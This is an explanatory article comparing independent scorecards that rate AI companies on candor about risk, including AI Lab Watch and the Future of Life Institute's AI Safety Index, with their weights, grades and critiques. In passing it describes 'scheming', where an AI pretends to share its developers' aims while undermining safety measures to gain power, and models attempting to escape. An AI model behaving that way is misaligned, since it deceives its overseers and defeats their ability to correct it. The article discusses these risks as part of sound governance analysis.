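# Independent scorecards of how openly AI companies speak about risk

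## What candor about risk means and who scores it

Several groups outside the AI industry publish scorecards that rate AI companies against a common set of safety criteria. Part of each rating usually concerns candor about risk, meaning whether a company says publicly what it believes and knows about the dangers of its own AI systems, including what is unwelcome. The two best-known scorecards are AI Lab Watch, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman ran from 2024 to September 2025, and the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Neither grades candor separately, so readers have to infer it from a broader safety score.

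Candor matters because the companies hold most of the evidence. Before releasing a model, a company may run dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The public learns the results mainly from the model card (also called a system card), which the company publishes with the model to describe its abilities, limits and safety tests. Outsiders have trouble telling when a card is thin or misleading. Until the spring of 2025, AI companies said that their models had no dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman objected at the time that the companies' own test reports did not support this claim for biology, as he recalled later that year in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. A careful reader could have seen this gap in the companies' argument, but not the reason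 for it. By the time he wrote that piece, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all changed position and said that their strongest models might substantially help extremists make bioweapons.

Near misses are even harder to see from outside. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 the year before, in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The archive's editors depend on outside submissions and on sources such as investigative journalists, so they would not normally learn of a near miss that stays inside a company.

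The companies also have commercial reasons both to understate and to overstate risk. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that test results on a model's abilities help to sell it, while results on its risks can invite lawsuits. But a warning that a product could end civilization also advertises the product's power. It may attract investors, or prompt rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A scorer therefore cannot assume that the company with the direst warnings is the most honest.

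### Four things a scorer could examine

The simplest thing to check is whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge that AI poses extreme risk, meaning the possibility of mass death, human extinction or society-wide damage. A quotation usually settles this, though the wording can be ambiguous. Most leading companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), lists loss of control over advanced AI among the most salient risks "within the public consciousness". That wording describes public concern without stating whether xAI shares it.

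Numbers make statements about risk less vague. A leader can give a probability of catastrophe, or a timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. If two executives both call the danger "serious", one may mean a chance of one in a thousand and the other a chance of one in four, and nobody can see the difference until they give figures.

A scorer could also ignore opinions and examine the evidence a company discloses, including its test results, its security breaches and the cases of misuse it has caught. This evidence bears most directly on the gap in knowledge between companies and everyone else. Outsiders also find it easiest to score, because they can check whether a document exists. But more disclosure is not always better. AI Lab Watch (Stein-Perlman, 2025) has a category called "risk info sharing", under which companies should share information on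 incidents, risks and capabilities but hold back some research on making models more capable.

The fourth area is lobbying, and whether a company tells lawmakers the same thing it tells the public. Mismatches can be large. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and legislative stance. Evidence is harder to gather than for the other three areas because much lobbying happens in private or through trade associations.

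A company can do well on one of these four and badly on another. Its chief executive may talk freely about extinction while its staff hide an awkward test result. None of the four directly shows what someone believes. An executive who sincerely thinks the danger is negligible, and says so, is being candid, no matter how wrong the opinion is.

### A public page of risk estimates

A commenter in an online forum proposed a single web page on which an unusually candid AI company might state its views on risk. The discussion was about whether AI companies should explain why they are building a technology that they themselves call dangerous. The commenter wrote sample text for the page, using numbers the commenter said were made up. In it, the company's leadership put the chance of AI killing more than a billion people at around 10%, and the chance of the company's own AI doing so within five years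 at around 3%. The sample also gave separate odds for an AI system taking over a large part of the world mostly on its own (10%) and for AI-assisted terrorism that kills more than a billion people (3%).

The page would also define terms such as "catastrophe" and "AI safety," which companies use loosely. A reader may not realize that the writer has a billion deaths in mind. Under the proposal, a company would define such words whenever it used them and link back to the page. The commenter would have accepted even a very optimistic page, because it would make the disagreement clear. The forum post that started the discussion went further, asking companies to state that their work could cause human extinction, explain why they are going ahead anyway, and name the specific observations that would make them consider stopping.

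The main argument for publishing such estimates is that regulators, employees and customers could challenge a figure and later compare it with what the company did. The main argument against is commercial. Customers may think the company mad, or not want to be seen buying from it, and whoever publishes first may draw the attention of regulators while a rival that dismisses the danger receives less scrutiny. Companies could avoid this by publishing simultaneously, though the coordination might raise antitrust problems. One participant doubted that publishing would do so much commercial harm, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already publicly put the chance of civilizational ruin at around 25% without any obvious loss of business. That is a fair point, but a remark in an interview commits only the speaker, whereas a company page would need approval from the board and the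 lawyers. That approval would make the page more valuable, but it is probably also why companies would resist publishing one. There is also no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds, so a figure like 10% is a judgment and can look more exact than it is.

### Who does the scoring

Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch alone and without funding. He listed actions that companies could take to make AI safer and gave each company a percentage for how far it had taken them, although he wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he saw the result mostly as a collection of information. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index, the latest in July 2026. Its reviewers look at single items of evidence, called indicators, such as whether leaders acknowledge extreme risks. The index groups these indicators into domains, and the reviewers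 give each company one letter grade per domain.

Four other efforts cover neighboring ground. They deal mostly with the disclosure of evidence, and none of them examines lobbying.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is the broadest scorecard on disclosure. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude.) For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, then showed each company its draft score and let it respond. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of that drop comes from differences between the two editions. The team wrote 55 new indicators and kept only nine of the old ones unchanged, often to set a higher standard. Six of the 13 companies also did not submit their own reports, whereas every company had done so the year before. But the team also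 found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish.

The overall score is a poor guide to candor about risk, because 34 of the 100 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the company's entry in the index, marks many items on training data and computing power "Not disclosed". OpenAI scores 35 points overall to Google's 41, but it satisfies three of the five indicators that deal specifically with risk, while Google satisfies one. Of the 13 companies in the index, twelve published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Two more indicators cover whether a company discloses security incidents and misuse, which is the closest the index comes to covering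 near misses.

Companies can also disclose information to governments, and two older studies found them weak at it. In October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit, the UK government issued 42 recommended practices, and six companies released their safety policies at its request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues gave each company zero, one or two points per practice in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Anthropic came first with 82% and Meta last with 48%, and no company did particularly well on sharing information with government authorities. Stein-Perlman co-wrote the review, so these scorecards are not entirely independent of one another.

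In the other study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided eight commitments that companies made from 2023 onward into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. The average was 52%, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied at 83%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. OpenAI missed the point for reporting its model's limitations, which measures candor about as directly as any other item on the list. Because the scores depended on public evidence, a company that briefed officials privately and left no public trace would get no credit for it. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even when their other conduct contradicted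 it. Neither study describes the companies as they are now.

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France, rates AI companies' safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks for it against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on an earlier round, describes a score of 100% as exemplary implementation, but in the later round the scorers read only the frameworks and did not check what the companies do. No company published probability and severity scores for its risk scenarios, and none defined its risk tolerance by combining the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI does say what it counts as severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars), but it does not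 state what probability of such harm it would accept.

SaferAI scores companies' disclosure by what they promise to do. xAI tied with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft for the top mark, 75%, for its commitment to tell the public about its risk assessments. Yet Stelling and colleagues themselves note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful internal practices but a sparse document would score badly. The focus on written commitments also helps explain why SaferAI places Meta a point above Google DeepMind, although both AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index put Google DeepMind ahead. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

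Changes to the frameworks show that candor about risk is different from commitment to safety. One version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 pace as its example. The next version refers only to "historical rates", and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change. In February 2026, after the scoring had closed, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. This looks like a bigger retreat, but Anthropic published its reasons at length. The removal would lower its score for safety commitments, though a scorer of candor would have to give it some credit for the explanation.

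## How AI Lab Watch scored companies

AI Lab Watch went online on April 30, 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) called the site a beta version and asked readers for advice, collaborators and an institution to house it. He had originally hoped to attract public attention, but he wrote in the discussion below the announcement that he had given up on this some weeks earlier and launched largely to find out whether the project was worth continuing. He thought that a scorecard would need criteria less focused on existential risk, scoring by recognized experts and a credible organization behind it to get attention, and he expected someone else to build one soon. The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its index the same year, with a panel of expert reviewers, and later drew on his tracking of companies' safety research.

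The first scorecard rated companies in areas including deployment, risk assessment, training, security and internal governance. In 2025 Stein-Perlman redid the content from scratch, as he explained in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. By July 13, 2025, the rebuilt AI Lab Watch rated seven companies in seven categories. He stopped maintaining it that September. The last issue of his newsletter, also called *AI Lab Watch*, came out the same month and covered the companies' policy advocacy.

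### From public evidence to a percentage

Stein-Perlman turned each action on his list of safety measures, or each small group of actions, into a criterion. He looked for public information on what each company was doing, gave the company a percentage for each criterion, and combined these into category scores and a total. He weighted both criteria and categories by how important they currently were for safety and how much the evidence could reveal. A low weight can therefore mean he thought a subject was minor or outsiders could not judge it well.

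The second problem mattered for computer security, for example. At the launch, a reader objected that Google had far more experience protecting its assets than OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the scorecard did not reflect this. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but had not found objective criteria that would capture Google's advantage using public information. A company that protects its systems well but says little about it will tend to score too low under this method.

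Risk assessment carries the most weight of the 2025 categories. It covers dangerous capability evaluations and preparations for checking whether a model will behave well when the stakes are high. AI Lab Watch also scored companies on whether they were preparing to prevent or catch "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Other criteria were whether companies published research on extreme risks, helped outside researchers, stopped customers from using their models to cause a catastrophe, and prepared to protect their models from theft by the world's most capable hackers. The planning category covered whether companies had worked out what they would do if dangerous capabilities arrived soon and safety turned out to be hard.

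The remaining category, risk info sharing, comes closest to measuring candor and accounts for 8% of the total score. The table gives the scores of Anthropic, which came first overall, and xAI, which came near the bottom, along with the points each category adds to each company's total.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points added | xAI's score | Points added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
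| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.88 | 1% | 0.27 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.63 | 2% | 0.42 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.52 | 0% | 0 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.44 | 0% | 0 |
| Prep for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.36 | 0% | 0 |
| **Risk info sharing** | **8%** | **35%** | **2.80** | **28%** | **2.24** |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.84 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 27.47 | | 2.93 |

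After rounding, these sums match the published totals of 27% and 3%. Risk info sharing made up about a tenth of Anthropic's total and about three quarters of xAI's, which would otherwise have been less than one point out of 100.

The other scores for risk info sharing were 32% for OpenAI, 13% for Google DeepMind, and 0% for Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek. xAI scored far higher than Google DeepMind here, even though Google DeepMind's total of 21% is seven times xAI's, so reading the totals as a ranking of candor would put those two companies in the wrong order. The category's weight is so low that a perfect score adds only eight points to a company's total.

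xAI does surprisingly well here, given how little test evidence it had to share. In the spring of 2025 Stein-Perlman wrote that the company did no dangerous capability evaluations, and its 1% for risk assessment suggests that he had seen little change by July. Its points for sharing information can hardly have come from test results, so a company can evidently be fairly open, by this measure, about risks it has barely investigated.

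The category descriptions do not mention what executives say in public about extreme risk or what their companies tell lawmakers. Stein-Perlman did address public statements in a forum comment, where he wrote that a responsible developer should talk about the "crazy situation it's in", the costs and benefits of its options, what it would do in different circumstances, and its views on the risks. He thought no company had done this, and he specifically denied that Anthropic had done so in "Core Views", its best-known essay on the subject. His standard is closer to the proposed page of risk estimates than to anything in the table.

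### Whether the test results supported the claims

In the spring of 2025, Stein-Perlman announced a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. The site analyzed the companies' dangerous capability evaluations, which almost nobody else was doing, as far as he knew. His main finding, published that June in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

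His clearest case is o3, which OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving beginners real help with making known biological weapons, which implies that they could not yet do so. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. o3 did so well on the first that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning that scores were getting too close to the maximum for the test to remain very useful. On the other three, OpenAI's model equaled or clearly beat the human experts. OpenAI did not explain how it concluded from these results that o3 could not yet give beginners real help, or what result would have changed its mind.

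OpenAI may have had a good argument, since a model can beat experts on written questions and still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work, where much of the skill is practical. OpenAI was candid about numbers that looked bad for it, but its report left out the argument that was supposed to make them reassuring, so nobody outside the company could check it. Google DeepMind disclosed less. For chemical and biological risks, it reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model to human experts, and it mentioned open-ended testing without sharing the details.

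Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies were underestimating what their models could do. Getting a model to perform as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation, may require giving it the right tools, letting it reason step by step, or allowing it several attempts. If testers don't do this, a low score may reflect the test setup rather than the model's ability. Meta once concluded from low scores that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense. Other researchers reran the tests, let the model use tools and reason step by step, and raised the score on one test from 5% to 100%. In its next report, Meta listed the lack of tools and step-by-step reasoning as a limitation but used the same method again. Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but its tests had not shown this.

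How a company counts attempts can greatly change a model's score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman said he cherry-picked his examples of poor elicitation because the companies published too little for a systematic study. The examples show that large errors happened, but not how common they were.

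One of his smaller examples bears more directly on honesty. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said that the model had saturated the company's version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, and that it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. Anthropic's report on the Claude 4 models did not mention this warning and said only that the models were below the threshold. Even if every statement in the later report is true, a reader would come away with too much confidence in the test.

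The companies' later change of position on bioweapons fits Stein-Perlman's criticism, but it does not prove that the earlier models were dangerous, since the newer ones were also more capable. He wanted companies to report their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds. He thought this should be easy, but that better elicitation and outside accountability would take more resources.

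### Promises, incidents and unanswered questions

Stein-Perlman also kept records that were not used in the scorecard, including a list of the companies' safety commitments, which he introduced in a post on May 31, 2024. He argued that a company with a good safety practice should announce it, because doing so makes the company more likely to continue and encourages its rivals to do the same. If a measure would be burdensome and ineffective for one company alone, the company could promise to adopt it once all its main competitors made the same promise. He also listed promises that no company had made, such as withdrawing a model that had demonstrably tried to escape and never using non-disparagement agreements, which forbid current or former staff to criticize the company.

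Another page recorded integrity incidents, such as broken promises and misleading statements. Stein-Perlman had intended to use it to compare the companies, but he gave up because he had little confidence in his overall judgments, as he explained in the discussion under his announcement, *New page*. This was partly because OpenAI and Anthropic said and promised more than their competitors, which he thought was good but gave them more chances to break their word. He knew of no incidents at xAI, apart from Elon Musk's personal conduct, because the company never talked about safety, and he warned readers not to infer that it was trustworthy. He gave Google DeepMind a little credit for its short entry, but noted that he lived in the San Francisco Bay Area and heard more about the companies there.

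Counting lapses is a seriously flawed way to measure honesty, because a company that says nothing has a clean record. AI Lab Watch avoids this problem by giving no points for silence in its risk info sharing row, but it has no row for whether a company's statements were true.

Stein-Perlman also sent questions directly to several companies in late April 2024, though he failed to reach Microsoft. He asked, for example, whether outside experts had tested Anthropic's Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities before its release, what could lead Meta to stop publishing its models for anyone to download, and how OpenAI's new whistleblower policy worked. He also asked companies to promise that they did not use non-disparagement agreements. Stein-Perlman (2024) reports in *Questions for labs* that one person replied in a personal capacity and answered none of the questions.

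The companies' silence is weaker evidence of secrecy than it may seem, because they had about a week to respond, Stein-Perlman said he had not tried hard, and one reader pointed out that nobody should answer some of these questions in writing without consulting lawyers. A better criticism is that he had to ask at all, since several questions were about policies the companies were already taking credit for.

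An Anthropic employee did later send corrections and clarify some of the company's policies. Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45% to 48% as a result. At that point he had received no substantive corrections from any other company. Anthropic thus gained three points by talking to the scorer, which seems fair if the score measures openness and less so if it measures safety. (Its fall to 27% in the 2025 version does not mean that Anthropic got worse, because Stein-Perlman had replaced the criteria.)

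### Objections from the first readers

The most detailed criticism at the launch came from a commenter involved in drafting AI safety legislation. The commenter wrote that the site claimed to cover extreme risks in general, but that its criteria mostly concerned rogue AI, meaning systems that escape human control. In the training category, a company got twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) as for red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The commenter thought that outsiders could actually assess red teaming, and that the points for oversight reflected the tastes of one community. Stein-Perlman called the feedback very helpful and said he disagreed with some of the facts, but did not give a full reply. The 2025 version still gives more weight to rogue AI, with 21%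 for scheming and 12% for misuse, although the large risk assessment category covers both.

The same commenter objected that companies earned many points for voluntary promises, which they could easily break. Stein-Perlman also doubted some promises. When another reader wanted OpenAI to get credit for pledging 20% of its computing power to a safety team, he replied that the pledge covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Since the industry's use of computing power was growing exponentially, that might be quite little by 2027. But he was reluctant to demand costly safeguards for models that were not yet dangerous, and suggested that a company might get credit for showing that it was ready to introduce them. Another participant objected that a company could then collect points by saying that it would do something later. Nobody solved this problem,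 which affects any scorecard that relies on public documents.

The commenter also wanted points for how companies behave when lawmakers propose rules, and thought this might separate good companies from bad ones better than the existing criteria. Stein-Perlman offered to link to a good account of the companies' advocacy if one existed, and later compiled a page himself. When asked separately about lobbying, he first argued that a company could reasonably support a law in public while privately trying to fix its flaws. He then called his comment misleading and agreed that companies should say more about their lobbying. The 2025 scorecard still had no category for lobbying.

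Another reader proposed a transparency row covering whether a company encourages whistleblowers and reports bad safety news as well as good. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to demonstrate this, because he wanted criteria that required as little personal judgment as possible. The reader suggested anonymous employee surveys, regular posts in which executives and staff air their disagreements, and progress reports on past promises. The best suggestion was a public commitment to report negative safety news. If a manager then hid a bad result, an employee would have firmer grounds for speaking out because they could point to a broken promise. The risk info sharing category meets part of this request by covering incidents and risks, but its description does not mention whistleblowers or the treatment of staff who disagree.

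The percentages drew objections again in 2025, when one reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean and thought it silly to put numbers on guesswork. Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers", and that the scores and weights were largely judgment calls. He kept the numbers because he thought they conveyed a lot of real information and knew of no better substitute. That defense is stronger for some comparisons than for others. Anthropic's three-point lead over OpenAI in risk info sharing could disappear if he changed his mind about a single criterion, but Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek would stay at or near zero however he weighted the criteria, because they had earned almost nothing on any of them.

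## How the AI Safety Index grades communication about risk

AI Lab Watch had no category for executives' public statements or for lobbying. The AI Safety Index has an indicator for each, but includes both in a broader letter grade instead of grading them separately. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and the French company Mistral, which is new to the index.

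### From evidence to a letter

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing and public messaging. They relied mainly on public documents, including model cards, research papers, company policies and transcripts of interviews and testimony. They preferred companies' own documents to secondary reporting, but used investigative journalism to learn about practices that companies had kept quiet.

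In April they also e-mailed each company a survey. Its 34 questions cover whistleblowing, outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered, and the other four companies did not. Some answers were unflattering. OpenAI, for example, said it had no written requirement to notify any external body, which the staff recorded under incident reporting. No section of the survey is devoted to how dangerous a company's leaders think AI is, so the index relies on what they have said about that elsewhere.

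The staff then sent the evidence to seven outside reviewers, most of them professors who work on AI safety or governance. Each reviewer graded the domains that matched their expertise. Reviewers give each domain one letter grade rather than grading its indicators separately, and each reviewer decides how much each indicator should count. The institute converts the letters into numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, down to 0 for an F). It averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

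### The ten indicators on information sharing

The domain on information sharing and public messaging has more indicators than any other.

| Indicator | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|
| System prompt transparency | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models |
| Behavior specification transparency | Whether it publishes a detailed account of how its models should behave |
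| G7 Hiroshima AI Process reporting | Whether it filed a voluntary public report on its safety practices |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Whether it signed the voluntary guidelines for complying with the EU's AI Act |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Whether it signed the pledges from the 2024 Seoul summit and published the safety framework they require |
| AI Safety Index survey engagement | Whether it answered the institute's survey |
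| Endorsement of the October 2025 superintelligence statement | Whether its leaders or staff signed a call to prohibit AI that far exceeds human abilities |
| Serious incident reporting and government notifications | What it promises to report, and what it has reported |
| Extreme-risk transparency and engagement | What the company and its leaders say about catastrophic harm |
| Policy engagement on AI safety regulations | Which laws it supports or opposes, directly or through trade associations |

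Only the last three deal directly with candor about risk. Five of the others mostly record whether a company signed or submitted something. The two on system prompts and behavior specifications help outsiders check whether a product behaves as its maker intended, but a company could publish both without saying anything about danger.

The incident indicator covers near misses and scheming by AI models, along with large-scale misuse and newly discovered capabilities that threaten national security. This is a better target than most scorecards have. But much of the evidence is promises to report incidents and published accounts of misuse by customers, which reveal little about near misses.

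### What counts as openness about extreme risk

For the extreme-risk indicator, reviewers consider how far a company and its leaders publicly recognize that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and how far they communicate about this proactively and "in an evidence-based and analytically grounded manner". Reviewers judge how often, how specifically and how prominently they speak about it, based on official blogs, testimony and leaders' communications, including statements leaders have signed.

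The definition excludes technical safety papers, model cards and formal safety frameworks because other indicators cover them. This should stop a company from earning credit twice for the same document, and it separates what leaders tell the public from what specialists can find in an appendix. But the institute's staff did not apply the exclusion strictly. In the entry for Meta, they cite the company's new safety framework as a sign of growing attention to catastrophic risk, and in the entry for Anthropic, they contrast the chief executive's warnings with the weakening of the company's framework. Anthropic's broken or withdrawn promises can fairly count in a safety grade, but they do not make the warnings less frequent, specific or prominent.

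The index has no separate indicator for timelines or probabilities of catastrophe. They appear only when Future of Life Institute staff quote an executive who has given one. The previous edition, for example, quoted Dario Amodei's forecast that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. A reviewer might reward such a forecast for being specific, but the definition does not require leaders to make one or reviewers to check whether it came true. The 2026 evidence repeats Amodei's 2023 warning to Congress that AI could enable the creation of bioweapons within two to three years. That period had almost ended when the reviewers received the evidence, but the entry does not say how the forecast had turned out.

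Reviewers grade the whole domain on an absolute scale, so every company could fail. To earn an A, a company must disclose detailed, verifiable information, cooperate fully with outside evaluations, and argue for stronger safety standards both in public and to legislators. A company can show some self-interest and still get a B if it shares the key information clearly, engages with outside processes, and supports most safety initiatives. A C goes to companies that share limited or curated information, cooperate selectively, and take mixed or neutral positions on regulation. Companies get a D when they rarely disclose anything meaningful, cooperate little or inconsistently, and play down risks or discourage stronger oversight. A company gets an F when it withholds or distorts safety information, fails to cooperate credibly, and puts out messaging that "actively undermines safety regulation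 or misleads the public on risk".

Only the description of the F grade clearly refers to deception. Because that description joins its criteria with "or", a company could fit it by fighting regulation while being truthful about the danger.

### How little one indicator weighs

If a reviewer gave the ten indicators equal weight, the extreme-risk indicator would count for a tenth of the domain grade. The domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, so the indicator would count for 1/60 of the total, or about 1.7%. A company that went from an F to an A on it would gain 4.0 × 1/60, or about 0.07 points overall. On the same assumption, each of the four indicators on safety frameworks would count for 1/24, two and a half times as much.

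The real weight of communication about risk in the AI Safety Index could be anything from zero to a sixth, because reviewers choose the weight themselves and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers can change AI Lab Watch's published weights and recalculate the scores, but nobody outside the institute can do that for the AI Safety Index.

Very small changes can nevertheless alter a letter. OpenAI scored 2.31 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which gave it a C+. In 2026 it scored 2.28 and got a C. The scores appear to be rounded down, since Anthropic's 2.66 also counts as a C+ although it is much closer to the 2.7 needed for a B-. The cutoff for a C+ is 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. (One passage of the 2026 report still gives OpenAI a C+.)

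Two of the eight reviewers also left between the two editions, and one new reviewer joined. If one of a domain's seven graders raises a company by a full letter, the company's overall score rises by 1/7 × 1/6, or about 0.024. That would have brought OpenAI to about 2.30 and probably restored its C+. The institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the domain on current harms. OpenAI's lower letter is therefore very weak evidence that the company became less safe, and even weaker evidence that it became less candid.

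### Candor and policy in the same grade

A company could publish every awkward test result, admit every near miss, and still fall short of an A because it had not campaigned for stricter rules. If it stayed neutral on regulation, that part of its record would match the description of a C. Readers therefore can't tell from the letter grade alone whether a company is truthful about risk.

The institute can reasonably argue that lobbying tests whether a company means what it says. An executive who warns the public about catastrophe while the company tells lawmakers there is little to worry about is misleading one audience or the other. But in many disputes over legislation, a company can consistently accept that the danger is extreme and think that a particular bill would do nothing about it, or that national rules would work better than state ones. The evidence on trade associations is especially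 hard to interpret. The staff list one association's opposition to an Illinois AI safety bill under both Google and Meta because both are members, but membership does not establish that either company agreed with the association's arguments.

The institute publishes its evidence separately for each indicator, so readers can partly avoid this problem by reading the entries on extreme risk and ignoring those on legislation. They will have to do their own grading, though.

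### A company that doubts the danger

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, does not accept that AI poses extreme risk. The institute's staff quote him calling the pursuit of human-level AI a "pseudo-religious endeavor" in 2024 and warnings about extreme risk "distraction tactics" in 2026. He has also argued that there is little scientific evidence for existential risk or for the claim that language models could help make bioweapons. He worries more about AI's influence on how people think and vote. He says large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

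Mistral is one of those smaller competitors, so these opinions suit its business. But Mensch has expressed them consistently for two years, and nothing in the institute's evidence suggests that he privately believes otherwise. Even if he is sincere, and therefore candid, he fails the first part of the indicator because he does not recognize the potential for catastrophe. An executive who privately thought the danger negligible but warned about it often, in detail and on prominent stages would score well.

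The grading scale has the same difficulty. To "downplay" a risk can mean dishonestly describing it as smaller than one believes it to be, or simply believing it is smaller than the reviewers do. The institute advises Mistral to engage substantively with existential safety and criticizes the company's leaders for downplaying or dismissing the risk, but it does not accuse them of hiding what they think.

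The indicator's second part, which calls for evidence and analysis, partly answers this objection. A skeptic who made a careful case against extreme risk might earn some credit from a fair-minded reviewer, while short dismissals in interviews would earn little. The institute could also reply that it never set out to measure sincerity. It says it included the indicator because openness about extreme risks shows a precautionary approach and helps the public debate policy. On that reading, the indicator measures a company's willingness to warn, which is useful to know but different from honesty.

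Mensch's beliefs also explain only a small part of Mistral's low score. The company does not publish its system prompts or a behavior specification, did not answer the survey, and has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The staff found no commitment to report incidents to governments. With equal weights, raising Mistral from an F to an A on extreme risk would lift its overall score from 0.33 to about 0.40, still far below the 0.7 needed for a D-.

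Mensch's skepticism also has limits. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*, he told a French commission of inquiry that modern models can orchestrate cyberattacks and that Mistral's own models could find the same software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. Admitting that his company's models have a dangerous ability was candid, but it also supported his argument that France did not need an American supplier.

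Mistral raised a different objection when the results came out, telling Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalizes companies like itself that release open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and fit with their own safeguards. The objection has some merit on disclosure, because anyone can test a downloaded model without the company's permission, and none of the ten indicators gives credit for that. But the download does not include the company's misuse records or internal test results, so it cannot replace the disclosures Mistral has not made.

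### The institute as campaigner and grader

The Future of Life Institute's website lists the index alongside campaigns such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, announced the 2026 results saying that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". Two of the ten indicators concern the institute's own projects: its survey and the superintelligence statement. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for going ahead. If all ten indicators were weighted equally, these two would together count for twice as much as everything a company's leaders say about extreme risk.

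The survey indicator is much easier to defend than the other one. The institute publishes the answers, so a company that responds has told the public something. Tegmark told Axios that companies at first had little or no interest in taking part, and the indicator gives them a reason to. However, a company that ignores the survey can lose marks twice, once for not answering and again in other domains where its answers would have served as evidence.

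Signing the superintelligence statement commits a person to supporting a ban, which someone could oppose as unenforceable while constantly warning that superintelligence might kill everyone. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, was the only company leader to sign. The staff also list his signature under the extreme-risk indicator, so reviewers may have given Z.ai credit for it twice. This cannot have changed the rankings much, since it separates Z.ai from eight companies whose leaders all declined or were silent. The index would still be better without the signature indicator, which gives critics an easy reason to dismiss the rest.

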